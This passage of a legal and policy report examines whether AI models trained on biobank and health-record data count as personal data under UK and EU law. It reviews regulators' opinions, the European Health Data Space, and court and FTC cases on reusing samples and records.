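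Fine-tuning has a weaker claim to count as research. Under the same draft, work that "merely customises existing technology" counts against a project unless it is unclear whether the customisation is possible. If the company fine-tunes an existing foundation model on the cohort's records with a standard script, its only uncertainty may be whether anybody will buy the result, and the ICO says commercial uncertainty alone isn't enough. A routine fine-tune for sale could therefore fall outside the research provisions, while an ambitious new model would fall inside them. This is legally sensible, and it also happens to exclude the kind of training that seems to carry the highest risk of memorisation.

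The company would find it harder to qualify in the EU. The EDPB presumes that a project is scientific research if it meets six factors:

- a methodical approach
- ethical standards
- results that others can verify
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to produce new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways

A project that misses some of these can still qualify, but the company must justify why it does. The EDPB's example of acceptable AI research is a start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university. The project has independent ethical review, and the start-up publishes a peer-reviewed paper and remains free to use the results commercially. A company that kept its methods secret and published no evaluation would look much more like the EDPB's counterexample, a retailer that analyses its customers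 for marketing.

Selling the model is a different activity from training it. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), its main statement on AI models, the EDPB notes that development and deployment may be separate processing for different purposes. It expects developers to explain early on whether they intend to sell or distribute the model, and whether the model is mainly for research or commercial use. If the weights contain personal data, each sale passes those data to a customer. An insurer that wants to set premiums isn't doing research, so a company selling to it can't rely on the presumption of compatibility or the research justification for using health data. The company would probably need participants' explicit consent to the sale.

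Keeping a trained model could also breach the limits on storing personal data if the model is not anonymous. Researchers may store personal data indefinitely if research is their only purpose, but the ICO says an organisation that relies on this exception must not later use the data for another purpose. A company therefore could not keep a non-anonymous model for ten years as research and then start selling it.

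The UK also forbids using the research provisions to support decisions about the people in the data, except in approved medical research. In an example from the ICO, an insurer studies its own customers' data to understand mortality and set future prices, and the ICO accepts that it can rely on its legitimate interests. So research can qualify even if the insurer plans to use it for pricing. But if a cohort participant applied for a policy and the insurer ran a cohort-trained model on her, this would come close to what the rule forbids if the weights still held information from her record. If they held none, the insurer would be using only the information about her on the application form.

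Nearly every objection to the sale therefore depends on whether the weights are personal data. If they are, the company has a serious legal problem; otherwise, data protection law doesn't restrict the sale, though the cohort's contract may.

### The EDPB's test of anonymity

In September 2024, the Irish data protection regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. National regulators had no common position. The EDPB answered in December that it does not always do so, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters even though nobody can find a specific record in the file. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately.

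A model cannot count as anonymous if its purpose is to supply information about the people whose data it was trained on. The European Data Protection Board's example is a voice model that imitates one person. For other models, a regulator should assess how likely it is that someone could extract personal data directly from the weights, and how likely it is that queries could reveal personal data, whether on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", taking into account every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

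If $e_i$ is the likelihood for person $i$ of direct extraction and $q_i$ the likelihood through queries, the test amounts to

$$\max_i\,\max(e_i,q_i)\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is whatever level counts as insignificant. The EDPB doesn't give a number. But the test is about the most exposed person, so a low average is not enough. A model that kept most patients safe and badly exposed a few, as in the experiments on scans, would fail.

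The European test is also broader than UK Biobank's AI policy, which doesn't cover membership inference, so a model could satisfy the policy and still fail the test. The EDPB says an attacker may achieve such inference "in realistic scenarios" and lists it among the attacks that developers should test for.

Developers have to supply evidence, and the EDPB suggests that regulators look at how they chose and reduced the training data, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how they tested the model. The documentation should ideally include the ratio of training data to parameters, a formal version of the rough storage calculations given earlier for Delphi-2M and Foresight. None of these items is decisive. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer's measures worked, it may find the developer in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if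 nobody has extracted a record.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a developer may be unable to honestly call a large model anonymous, because nobody knows how to prove that no participant is exposed. Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ comes closest to such a proof. The EDPB has left the details to guidelines on anonymisation, and in April 2026 it set up a team to finish them faster (EDPB, 2026).

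The opinion guides EU regulators but doesn't bind the UK's ICO, which has been preparing its own guidance on anonymising data for research. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026), the consultation on the draft ran from 24 August to 19 October.

### *EDPS v SRB* and who holds the data

Nine months after the EDPB's opinion, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody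 had told them their comments would go to a third party. The EDPS agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision, and the EDPS appealed.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary of the ruling, reports that the court confirmed that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be personal for the sender but not for the recipient. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had a duty to inform people, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because the duty arose when the SRB collected the comments and knew who had written them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

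The court decided the case under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's concept of personal data is essentially the GDPR's. For cohorts, the part of the ruling about informing people may be more important. A biobank can't leave participants uninformed about a company that trains models on its data just because the company sees only coded records. If the biobank knows when it collects the data that it will share them with AI developers, it should tell participants, or at least describe the kind of recipient. The examples of companies in UK Biobank's early leaflets would poorly describe a firm that develops general-purpose models.

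### One genomic model in several hands

In a Finnish version of the riskiest case described earlier, a lab fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter genomic model on the genomes of 500 people with one inherited heart disease and wants to post the resulting add-on file online.

Under the EDPB's test, the lab would struggle to show that the file is anonymous. Even an add-on of ten million numbers would have 20,000 for each patient, and just knowing that a patient's data was used for training would reveal their diagnosis. The EDPB also expects regulators to consider outside information that an attacker could obtain, such as a relative's genome. Planted sequences have been extracted from a model of this size. This doesn't prove that the file would expose a patient, but the lab has the burden of proving that the file is anonymous.

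The court's ruling complicates the answer, because it depends on who holds the file.

| Holder | What they could link the file to | Are the weights likely to be personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The biobank that recruited the patients | Names and genomes | Yes |
| The lab, with coded genomes | The full training data, but no names | Probably, since genomes can be traced through relatives |
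| A genealogy company | Named genomes of customers and their relatives | Probably |
| A software firm with no genetic data | Very little | Perhaps not |

If the lab gave the file only to the software firm, under a contract that forbade attacks on it, the firm could reasonably argue that it held no personal data. The EDPB's position gives this argument some support, since it allows regulators to expect less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to everybody. The argument fails if the lab posts the file online, because the genealogy company can then download it as easily as the software firm, and the lab cannot control who does.

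So the ruling helps controlled sharing much more than open release. Oddly, it could also mean that the same file is subject to data protection law when one organisation holds it but not when another does. A firm that holds a model's weights but no genetic data might later buy a genealogy database, and the unchanged weights would then become personal data. Contracts for sharing models should cover this, for example by requiring the holder to delete the weights before it acquires data that could identify participants.

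### If the training was unlawful

Opinion 28/2024 also covers models trained unlawfully on personal data. If such a model still contains personal data and the same organisation keeps using it, the EDPB says regulators should decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another organisation uses it, regulators should consider whether that organisation checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. This check should be more thorough when the later use carries more risk. A hospital buying a disease model should therefore ask which cohort's data it was trained on and under what permission.

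If the developer anonymises an unlawfully trained model, however, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation, and the EDPB considers that the unlawful training should not affect that operation. This follows from the definition of personal data, but it is uncomfortable because a group that broke the rules could keep the benefit by proving that nobody can be identified from its model. Regulators could still punish the original breach. This branch of the law would do little for participants who object to how a company used their records rather than to the risk of exposure. If a regulator found that Foresight's training lacked a proper legal basis, proof that its weights were anonymous would resolve the GDPR problem with the weights, but not the doctors' complaint about the purpose of the training.

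### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have added a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR, under which information would not count as personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. This is close to the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, but a general definition would apply well beyond the facts of that case. For trained models, the change would have strengthened the position of the software firm in the table.

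The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that change in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the existing definition, add standards for pseudonymisation and "streamline AI training". The privacy campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the changes create "massive loopholes for AI". The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports fears that the package could weaken protections.

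None of this is law yet, because the Council still has to agree a text with the European Parliament. The Commission's proposal also includes provisions on scientific research and compatible purposes, which the negotiators could change. Until they finish, a European cohort should plan around the existing GDPR and the court's ruling rather than release a model in the hope that a later definition will make the release lawful.

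### The European Health Data Space

The largest change for EU cohorts is Regulation 2025/327, which sets up the European Health Data Space and entered into force on 26 March 2025. The regulation, which does not apply to British cohorts, gives researchers and companies a common route to obtain health data for purposes other than treating the patient.

Each member state must set up at least one health data access body. An applicant tells this body which data it wants, what it will use them for and what safeguards it will apply. If the body approves, it issues a data permit, normally within three months of receiving a complete application. The permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. Hospitals, registries, biobanks and other holders must then supply the data, so a biobank can't refuse simply because it objects to the project.

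The Regulation names the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms among the permitted purposes, including for medical devices and AI systems. Training a health model on these data will therefore not depend on a broad reading of "research". The work must still be scientific research related to health or care, contribute to aims such as public health or the safety of treatment, and be meant to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A disease model would easily meet these conditions, but an AI company that wanted hospital records to improve a general chatbot would have a much weaker claim.

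The Regulation also bans permit holders from using the data to make decisions that harm people, to exclude them from insurance or raise their premiums, or to advertise. These bans are clearer than anything in UK Biobank's AI policy, but they leave a gap when a permit holder trains a model and an insurer buys it. The bans cover the use of data obtained under a permit, so if the weights are anonymous, the insurer could argue that it has never used such data. An access body could close much of this gap by setting conditions on the finished model in the permit.

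The system includes people unless they opt out, which makes it more like Foresight than a biobank. People can opt out without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Opting out doesn't affect permits that the access body has already issued. If someone in Finland opts out the day after a company receives a ten-year permit, the company can keep training models on that person's data until the permit ends. Member states can also override the opt-out for certain important public purposes.

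Researchers must work in a secure processing environment and can take out only data that are not personal. In practice, a trained model can therefore leave only if it meets the EDPB's test of anonymity. Staff at access bodies will have to decide whether the weights could reveal anyone's personal data, as staff at Dundee already do. Permit holders must also publish their results, in anonymous form, within 18 months of finishing. A group could do this by publishing accuracy scores and a description of its method while keeping the weights inside the environment.

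Member states can keep stricter rules for human genetic data, other molecular data, and data from wellness apps and biobanks. A country could use such rules to preserve a consent requirement that its biobank's participants relied on when they joined. But genomic models need data from large and varied populations, and a company pooling genomes from ten countries may face ten sets of extra conditions. Even with federated training, developers might have to follow the strictest country's rules when they export the combined model.

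The rules on research use start in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The Regulation's general provisions apply |
| 26 March 2029 | Research access to most types of data, including health records, disease registries and biobank data |
| 26 March 2031 | Research access to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials and research cohorts |

Biobank data in general fall under the 2029 date, but genomes are a separate category with a 2031 date, so an access body may be able to offer a biobank's linked diagnoses two years before it can offer the genomes. Until 2031, European cohorts will continue to decide most requests to train genomic models under their own consent forms, national laws and access committees.

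## Court and regulatory cases on earlier reuse of samples and records

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer may train a model on biobank or cohort data. The ICO has looked into both Foresight and the UK Biobank breach but has issued no public ruling on either. The closest precedents concern blood samples and hospital records that an institution collected for one purpose and used for another. Most of these cases settled or failed on procedural grounds, so custodians can't treat them as approval of the reuse.

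### Blood samples from the Havasupai

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon, had asked for the diabetes research themselves. According to the Court of Appeals of Arizona in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, in 1989 to look into an apparent epidemic of the disease. Martin approached Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the tribe probably wouldn't be interested in that, but she almost immediately applied for a schizophrenia grant.

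Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. They soon concluded that diabetes was spreading too fast for genetics to explain. Scientists at several institutions kept using the samples for at least four doctoral dissertations and papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration papers contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon.

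According to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, participants had signed a form that let researchers "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which was broad enough to permit the additional studies. This defence is convincing for the research on schizophrenia but much less so for the research on migration, which is not a disorder. Participants had also given blood believing it might lead to a cure for diabetes. A custodian that relies on a broad consent form to justify model training has the same problem if the accompanying leaflets and conversations suggested a narrower use.

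No court decided whether the form or the conversations should count. The tribe demanded $50 million and 52 of its members demanded a further $10 million, and the parties spent years arguing over whether the demand letters contained enough facts to support those sums. A trial judge ruled that they did not and dismissed both cases. The appeal court revived the cases in 2008, with one judge dissenting, and the parties settled in April 2010.

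Under the settlement, 41 tribe members shared $700,000, or about $17,000 each. The individual plaintiffs had demanded about $190,000 each. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced that the board had apologised and would return the blood. Mello and Wolf (2010) observe in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent for storing samples and using them in later research.

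The case is also discouraging for groups. A federal court dismissed the tribe's claim as guardian of its members, though it let the tribe refile with claims of its own, such as fraud and trespass. A community that objected to what a genomic model implied about its ancestry might face a similar obstacle. The announced terms also did not include withdrawing the published papers, so the tribe could take back the blood samples but not the findings. A cohort that deletes its training records while a lab keeps the model weights would be in much the same position.

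### Newborn blood spots

American hospitals prick newborns' heels and dry the blood on cards to test for serious diseases, usually without needing the parents' consent. Texas used to discard the cards after a time. From 2002 it kept them and let researchers use some, according to Fox News' *Texas health authorities to destroy baby blood taken without consent* (2009). Parents sued in March 2009, accepting the testing but objecting to the storage and research.

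In *Beleno v. Lakey* (2009), state officials argued that the parents feared only possible future misuse, which is not an injury that a federal court can hear. The judge, in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, held that continuing storage was itself an injury and let the main constitutional claims proceed. Texas had meanwhile passed a law that allowed parents to have a card destroyed. The judge thought this didn't end the dispute, partly because the parents would still not know whether someone had already extracted information such as a DNA profile.

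A participant could use the same reasoning against a trained model, arguing that weights which retain her data are still storing it even after her original record is deleted. But this was an early ruling on whether the case could go ahead, and the state settled three months later.

Texas agreed to destroy every card from before 27 May 2009. Reports of the total range from 4 million to more than 5 million. A year later, The Texas Tribune's *Lawsuit Alleges DSHS Sold Baby DNA Samples* (2010) reported that at least 8,800 samples, or about 0.2%, had not been destroyed because the state no longer held them. Hundreds had gone to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database to identify missing persons. The parents didn't know this when they settled because, as The Texas Tribune's *DSHS Turned Over Hundreds of DNA Samples to Feds* (2010) explains, the case ended before the state would have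 had to hand over its documents. Other parents then brought a second suit in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas. In *Higgins v. Texas Department of Health Services* (2011), the judge granted the state's motion to dismiss in part and treated the rest as moot.

Unlike a stray blood card, which exposes one child, a stray copy of a model contains everything the original did. Anyone settling a dispute over a trained model should therefore find out who holds the weights before agreeing to their deletion.

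The disputes over samples also differed in what happened to the information that laboratories had already taken from them.

| Dispute | Blood samples | Information from the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2009 | Destroyed, apart from those held elsewhere | Not covered by the state's announcement |
| Havasupai, 2010 | Returned | Withdrawal of papers not among the announced terms |
| Minnesota, 2014 | About 1.1 million cards destroyed | Test results destroyed too |
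| Michigan, 2025 | The plaintiffs' samples returned or destroyed | The state may keep it |

Minnesota went furthest, planning to destroy 1.1 million newborn blood samples after a settlement with 21 families (MPR News, *After settlement, Minn. to destroy 1.1M newborn blood samples*, 2014). The Michigan case is the most recent and the only one of the four in which an appeal court ruled on the data. A trial judge had ordered the state to return or destroy the plaintiffs' blood spots and the associated data. In June 2025 the Sixth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Kanuszewski, et al. v. Mich. Dep’t of Health & Hum. Servs* and cancelled the order to destroy the data. The judges found that the parents had not proved a property interest in the blood or the data. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Won’t Consider Michigan Newborn Blood Screening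 Case*, 2026).

After the 2025 ruling, the parents' lawyer mentioned AI as a reason to worry about what the state might do with the data, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rules Michigan's newborn blood screening program constitutional*. The case did not involve AI, but one part of the court's reasoning would apply fairly easily to training a model. Courthouse News quotes the judges as holding that the state did not "search" the children when it used their blood to calibrate equipment, because this revealed nothing about any individual child. A state that trained a model could make the same argument, and it would be a good one unless the model had memorised somebody's record.

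*Kanuszewski* makes it harder for Americans to argue that they own what a laboratory has learned from their blood. The case concerned constitutional limits on a state government, so it doesn't affect promises made by a biobank in a consent form or by a researcher in a contract.

### A biobank with a new owner

In Sardinia, a collection of samples and records changed owners while its research purpose stayed broadly the same. The company SharDNA had collected DNA, medical histories and family trees from about 12,000 people in Ogliastra, an isolated mountain district where people often live to a great age. SharDNA later went into liquidation, and in 2016 Tiziana Life Sciences, a London biotechnology firm, bought the collection for about €258,000, or a little over €20 per participant.

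Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, blocked use of the data that October. It said that participants had given their data to a particular organisation, and that the new owner had to inform them and ask for consent again. Tiziana challenged the decision, and a court in Cagliari ruled for the company in 2017. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such disputes, reportedly ruled for the regulator in 2021.

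The disagreement matters for models because weights are assets too. UK Biobank treats them as the property of the researcher who trained them, and a start-up that goes bankrupt may have little else to sell. If the weights contain personal data, a buyer would have to contact the participants under the Garante's approach, which is nearly impossible if the buyer has never known their names. Whether or not the weights are personal data, a cohort could guard against unwanted sales with a contract that requires its approval before a trained model is transferred to a new owner.

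### A daughter's claim over her father's records

The clearest court victory for someone who objected to the reuse of health records came in Iceland, where Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir won a case about her late father's records. A 1998 law authorised a national database of medical records for research and health planning, and the government licensed Íslensk erfðagreining, known abroad as deCODE genetics, to build and run it. People could opt out, but the law made no provision for opting out on behalf of the dead. Ragnhildur asked to keep the records of her father, who had died in 1991, out of the database, and the Medical Director of Health refused.

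In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court held that Ragnhildur couldn't opt out on her late father's behalf, because personal rights end at death. But she did have a privacy interest of her own, since his records might reveal hereditary traits they shared. The state had offered no expert evidence against this.

She also won on de-identification. The court accepted that the planned encryption of identity numbers was practically unbreakable. But it pointed out that a person's age, municipality, marital status, education and profession, together with a particular disease, might identify them without a name. In a town of 2,000, perhaps 25 people share any given age, and probably no more than one of them is a divorced teacher with Crohn's disease. The law did not prevent such detailed information from entering the database.

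The company would have answered outsiders' queries but could not have given them direct access to the records. The state told the court that the answers would be purely statistical. The court objected that nobody had defined what queries users could make or what form the answers would take, and that supervision by committees could not replace clear rules in the law.

A custodian that keeps a model's weights on its own server and lets outsiders query it would offer something similar. The objection may be stronger for a generative model, because people can ask it almost anything and nobody can list the possible answers in advance. The ruling fits Foresight better than UK Biobank because Iceland's database, like Foresight, would have used patients' records without their explicit consent.

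The judgment is of limited help to relatives in general, because Guðmundsdóttir's father was dead and had expressed no wish that conflicted with hers. If Joan's brother objected to her joining a cohort, a court would have to weigh his privacy against her freedom to take part in research, which the Icelandic judges did not have to do. The order covered only the records of Guðmundsdóttir's father and did not abolish the database, though nobody ever built it.

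### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The leading British dispute over patient records and an AI company concerns identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients, which the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave to DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, in 2015. DeepMind used them to develop and test Streams, an app that warned doctors about acute kidney injury. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results, and the dispute involved no trained model.

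The ICO concluded in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not have expected their records to be used to test an app, and the trust had told them too little about it. The ICO did not fine the trust but required it to establish a proper legal basis for the work, complete a privacy assessment and commission an independent audit.

The trust had justified sharing the records as part of patients' direct care. Using the app to treat patients may well count as direct care, but testing it on the records of people who may never have had a kidney problem is harder to describe that way. The same distinction applies to a hospital that wants to train a prediction model on the records of everyone it has ever treated.

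Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, then sued Google and DeepMind in a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest in the claim (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). His claim was for misuse of private information, a wrong that judges developed separately from data protection law. In 2021 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar mass claim under data protection law in *Lloyd v Google*, because compensation under the old Data Protection Act required proof of what each person had suffered.

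The privacy route failed as well. In a representative action, the court may consider only facts that are true of every member of the class. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) describes the result as a test of whether the "lowest common denominator" claimant would lose. If $v_i$ is the compensation that patient $i$ could win by suing alone, the most that a class of $N$ people can recover together is

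$$N\times\min_i v_i$$

Some of the 1.6 million patients had probably made one brief visit that left nothing sensitive on record, and others had talked publicly about their treatment. Their individual claims might be worth nothing. Because the representative claim had to value everyone's loss at the lowest amount any patient could recover, the total would then be zero, however badly the transfer affected other patients. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). According to Henderson Chambers' *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (2025), the judges concluded that such claims are "always going to be very difficult to bring".

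The courts decided that 1.6 million people could not use this procedure to claim compensation from the companies. That did not contradict the ICO's earlier finding that the trust was at fault.

The EDPB's test of anonymity considers the most exposed person, whereas a representative action depends on the least exposed. If a model has memorised 50 patients out of 200,000, it still contains personal data under the EDPB's test, but a representative action on behalf of all 200,000 would recover nothing. The 50 could sue separately, but they would first have to discover that they were among the 50, and only someone who can attack the model could tell them. This form of group action is therefore least suited to memorisation that is rare and severe, which is the pattern in the experiments on scans.

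5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) concludes that *Prismall* probably ends this type of claim. Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google* argues that Parliament should reconsider extending to data protection the more flexible group procedure it created under the Consumer Rights Act. Hausfeld is a law firm that brings group claims, so it has an interest in the change, but it seems right about the problem, since very few patients could afford to bring a case like this alone for the sum they might win.

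### Hospital records that trained Google's models

*Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago* is the closest case to this report's subject because Google trained models. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described a research partnership that began in 2017 and aimed to predict patients' future medical events and reduce hospital readmissions. The University of Chicago gave Google de-identified records on every adult its hospital treated between January 2010 and June 2016. The records still contained treatment dates, and they included doctors' notes with identifying details removed.

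Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital in June 2015, argued that the university had broken its written promises to protect his privacy, and that Google could re-identify patients by combining the records with its other data. Treatment dates make this plausible in principle, because a company that knows where a person's phone was on four particular days may need little else to find the matching hospital record.

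The trial judge dismissed the case in 2020, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal in July 2023 for a different reason. Federal courts may hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury, and Dinerstein did not allege that anybody had identified him. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023), the judges found no standing because the university had stripped identifying details from the records. The docket on PacerMonitor shows that they changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction, so they did not rule on whether the university had kept its promises or whether Google was entitled to train on the records.

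Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) calls the outcome "a major win for privacy compliance officers". It was a major win for keeping such claims out of federal court, but it gives very little guidance on what a hospital may do with its patients' records. State courts also don't have to apply the federal rule on standing.

Crisham (2024), in *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?*, criticises the court for rejecting the contract claim without reaching its merits. The criticism has some force. Most people would say that a hospital breaks its word if it discloses records it promised not to disclose, even if nothing further happens to the patient. Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, a cohort participant whose data use agreement or consent form was ignored might have no remedy in federal court until someone identified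 her.

A court in Texas had taken a broader view of standing in *Beleno*, accepting continued storage as a sufficient injury. But the parents in that case were suing a state that had kept physical blood samples without asking them. The Supreme Court has also tightened the standing rules since 2009, so standing would probably be harder to establish today in a claim modelled on *Beleno*.

Since Dinerstein sued, researchers have shown that a language model trained on doctors' notes can disclose a patient's HIV diagnosis to someone who knows little more than an appointment reminder contains. A patient who could show that a particular model disclosed her diagnosis in this way would have a much better claim to a concrete injury. But she would need access to the model to test it, and a court would normally order the company to give her access only after accepting that she had standing.

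### Orders to delete a model

The plaintiffs in these cases mostly wanted money or the destruction of samples. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further and made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built on users' photos, after accusing it of misleading users about the technology. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to similar terms in 2023.

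The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the photos. If a lab trained a model on data from 20 cohorts and had misused the data from one, it would lose the whole model under an order with that wording. Labs therefore have a good practical reason to record which data went into each training run, and to keep a version trained without any dataset whose permissions are in doubt.

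Such an order could apply to some models trained on cohort data, but probably not most. The FTC generally has authority over businesses rather than charities, and it has none over other federal agencies such as NIH. UK Biobank and most university labs would therefore be outside its authority. The FTC could act against a company that trained a model on cohort data, particularly if the company had told participants that it would use their records only for health research and then sold forecasts to insurers. If the company had kept its promises and stayed within its approved project, the FTC would have little to accuse it of, even if participants had never imagined the model.

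In 2023 the FTC also brought a case over genetic data, accusing the DNA testing firm 1Health, formerly Vitagene, of changing its privacy policy to allow wider sharing without properly telling existing customers. The settlement required the firm to have old DNA samples destroyed. The case did not involve model training, but a company that quietly changed its terms to allow it would be doing something quite similar.

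All these companies settled, so no court has decided how far the FTC's authority extends when a company refuses to delete a valuable model and argues that most of what the model learned came from data the company was entitled to use.

European regulators can act against charities and universities as well as companies. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB says regulators may order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if lesser measures would not be enough. The ICO has similar powers under UK law but has not publicly used them against a model trained on cohort data. A cohort can also rely on its own contract. NIH already requires labs to destroy generative models when a project closes, and it can enforce this without showing that anyone was deceived or harmed.
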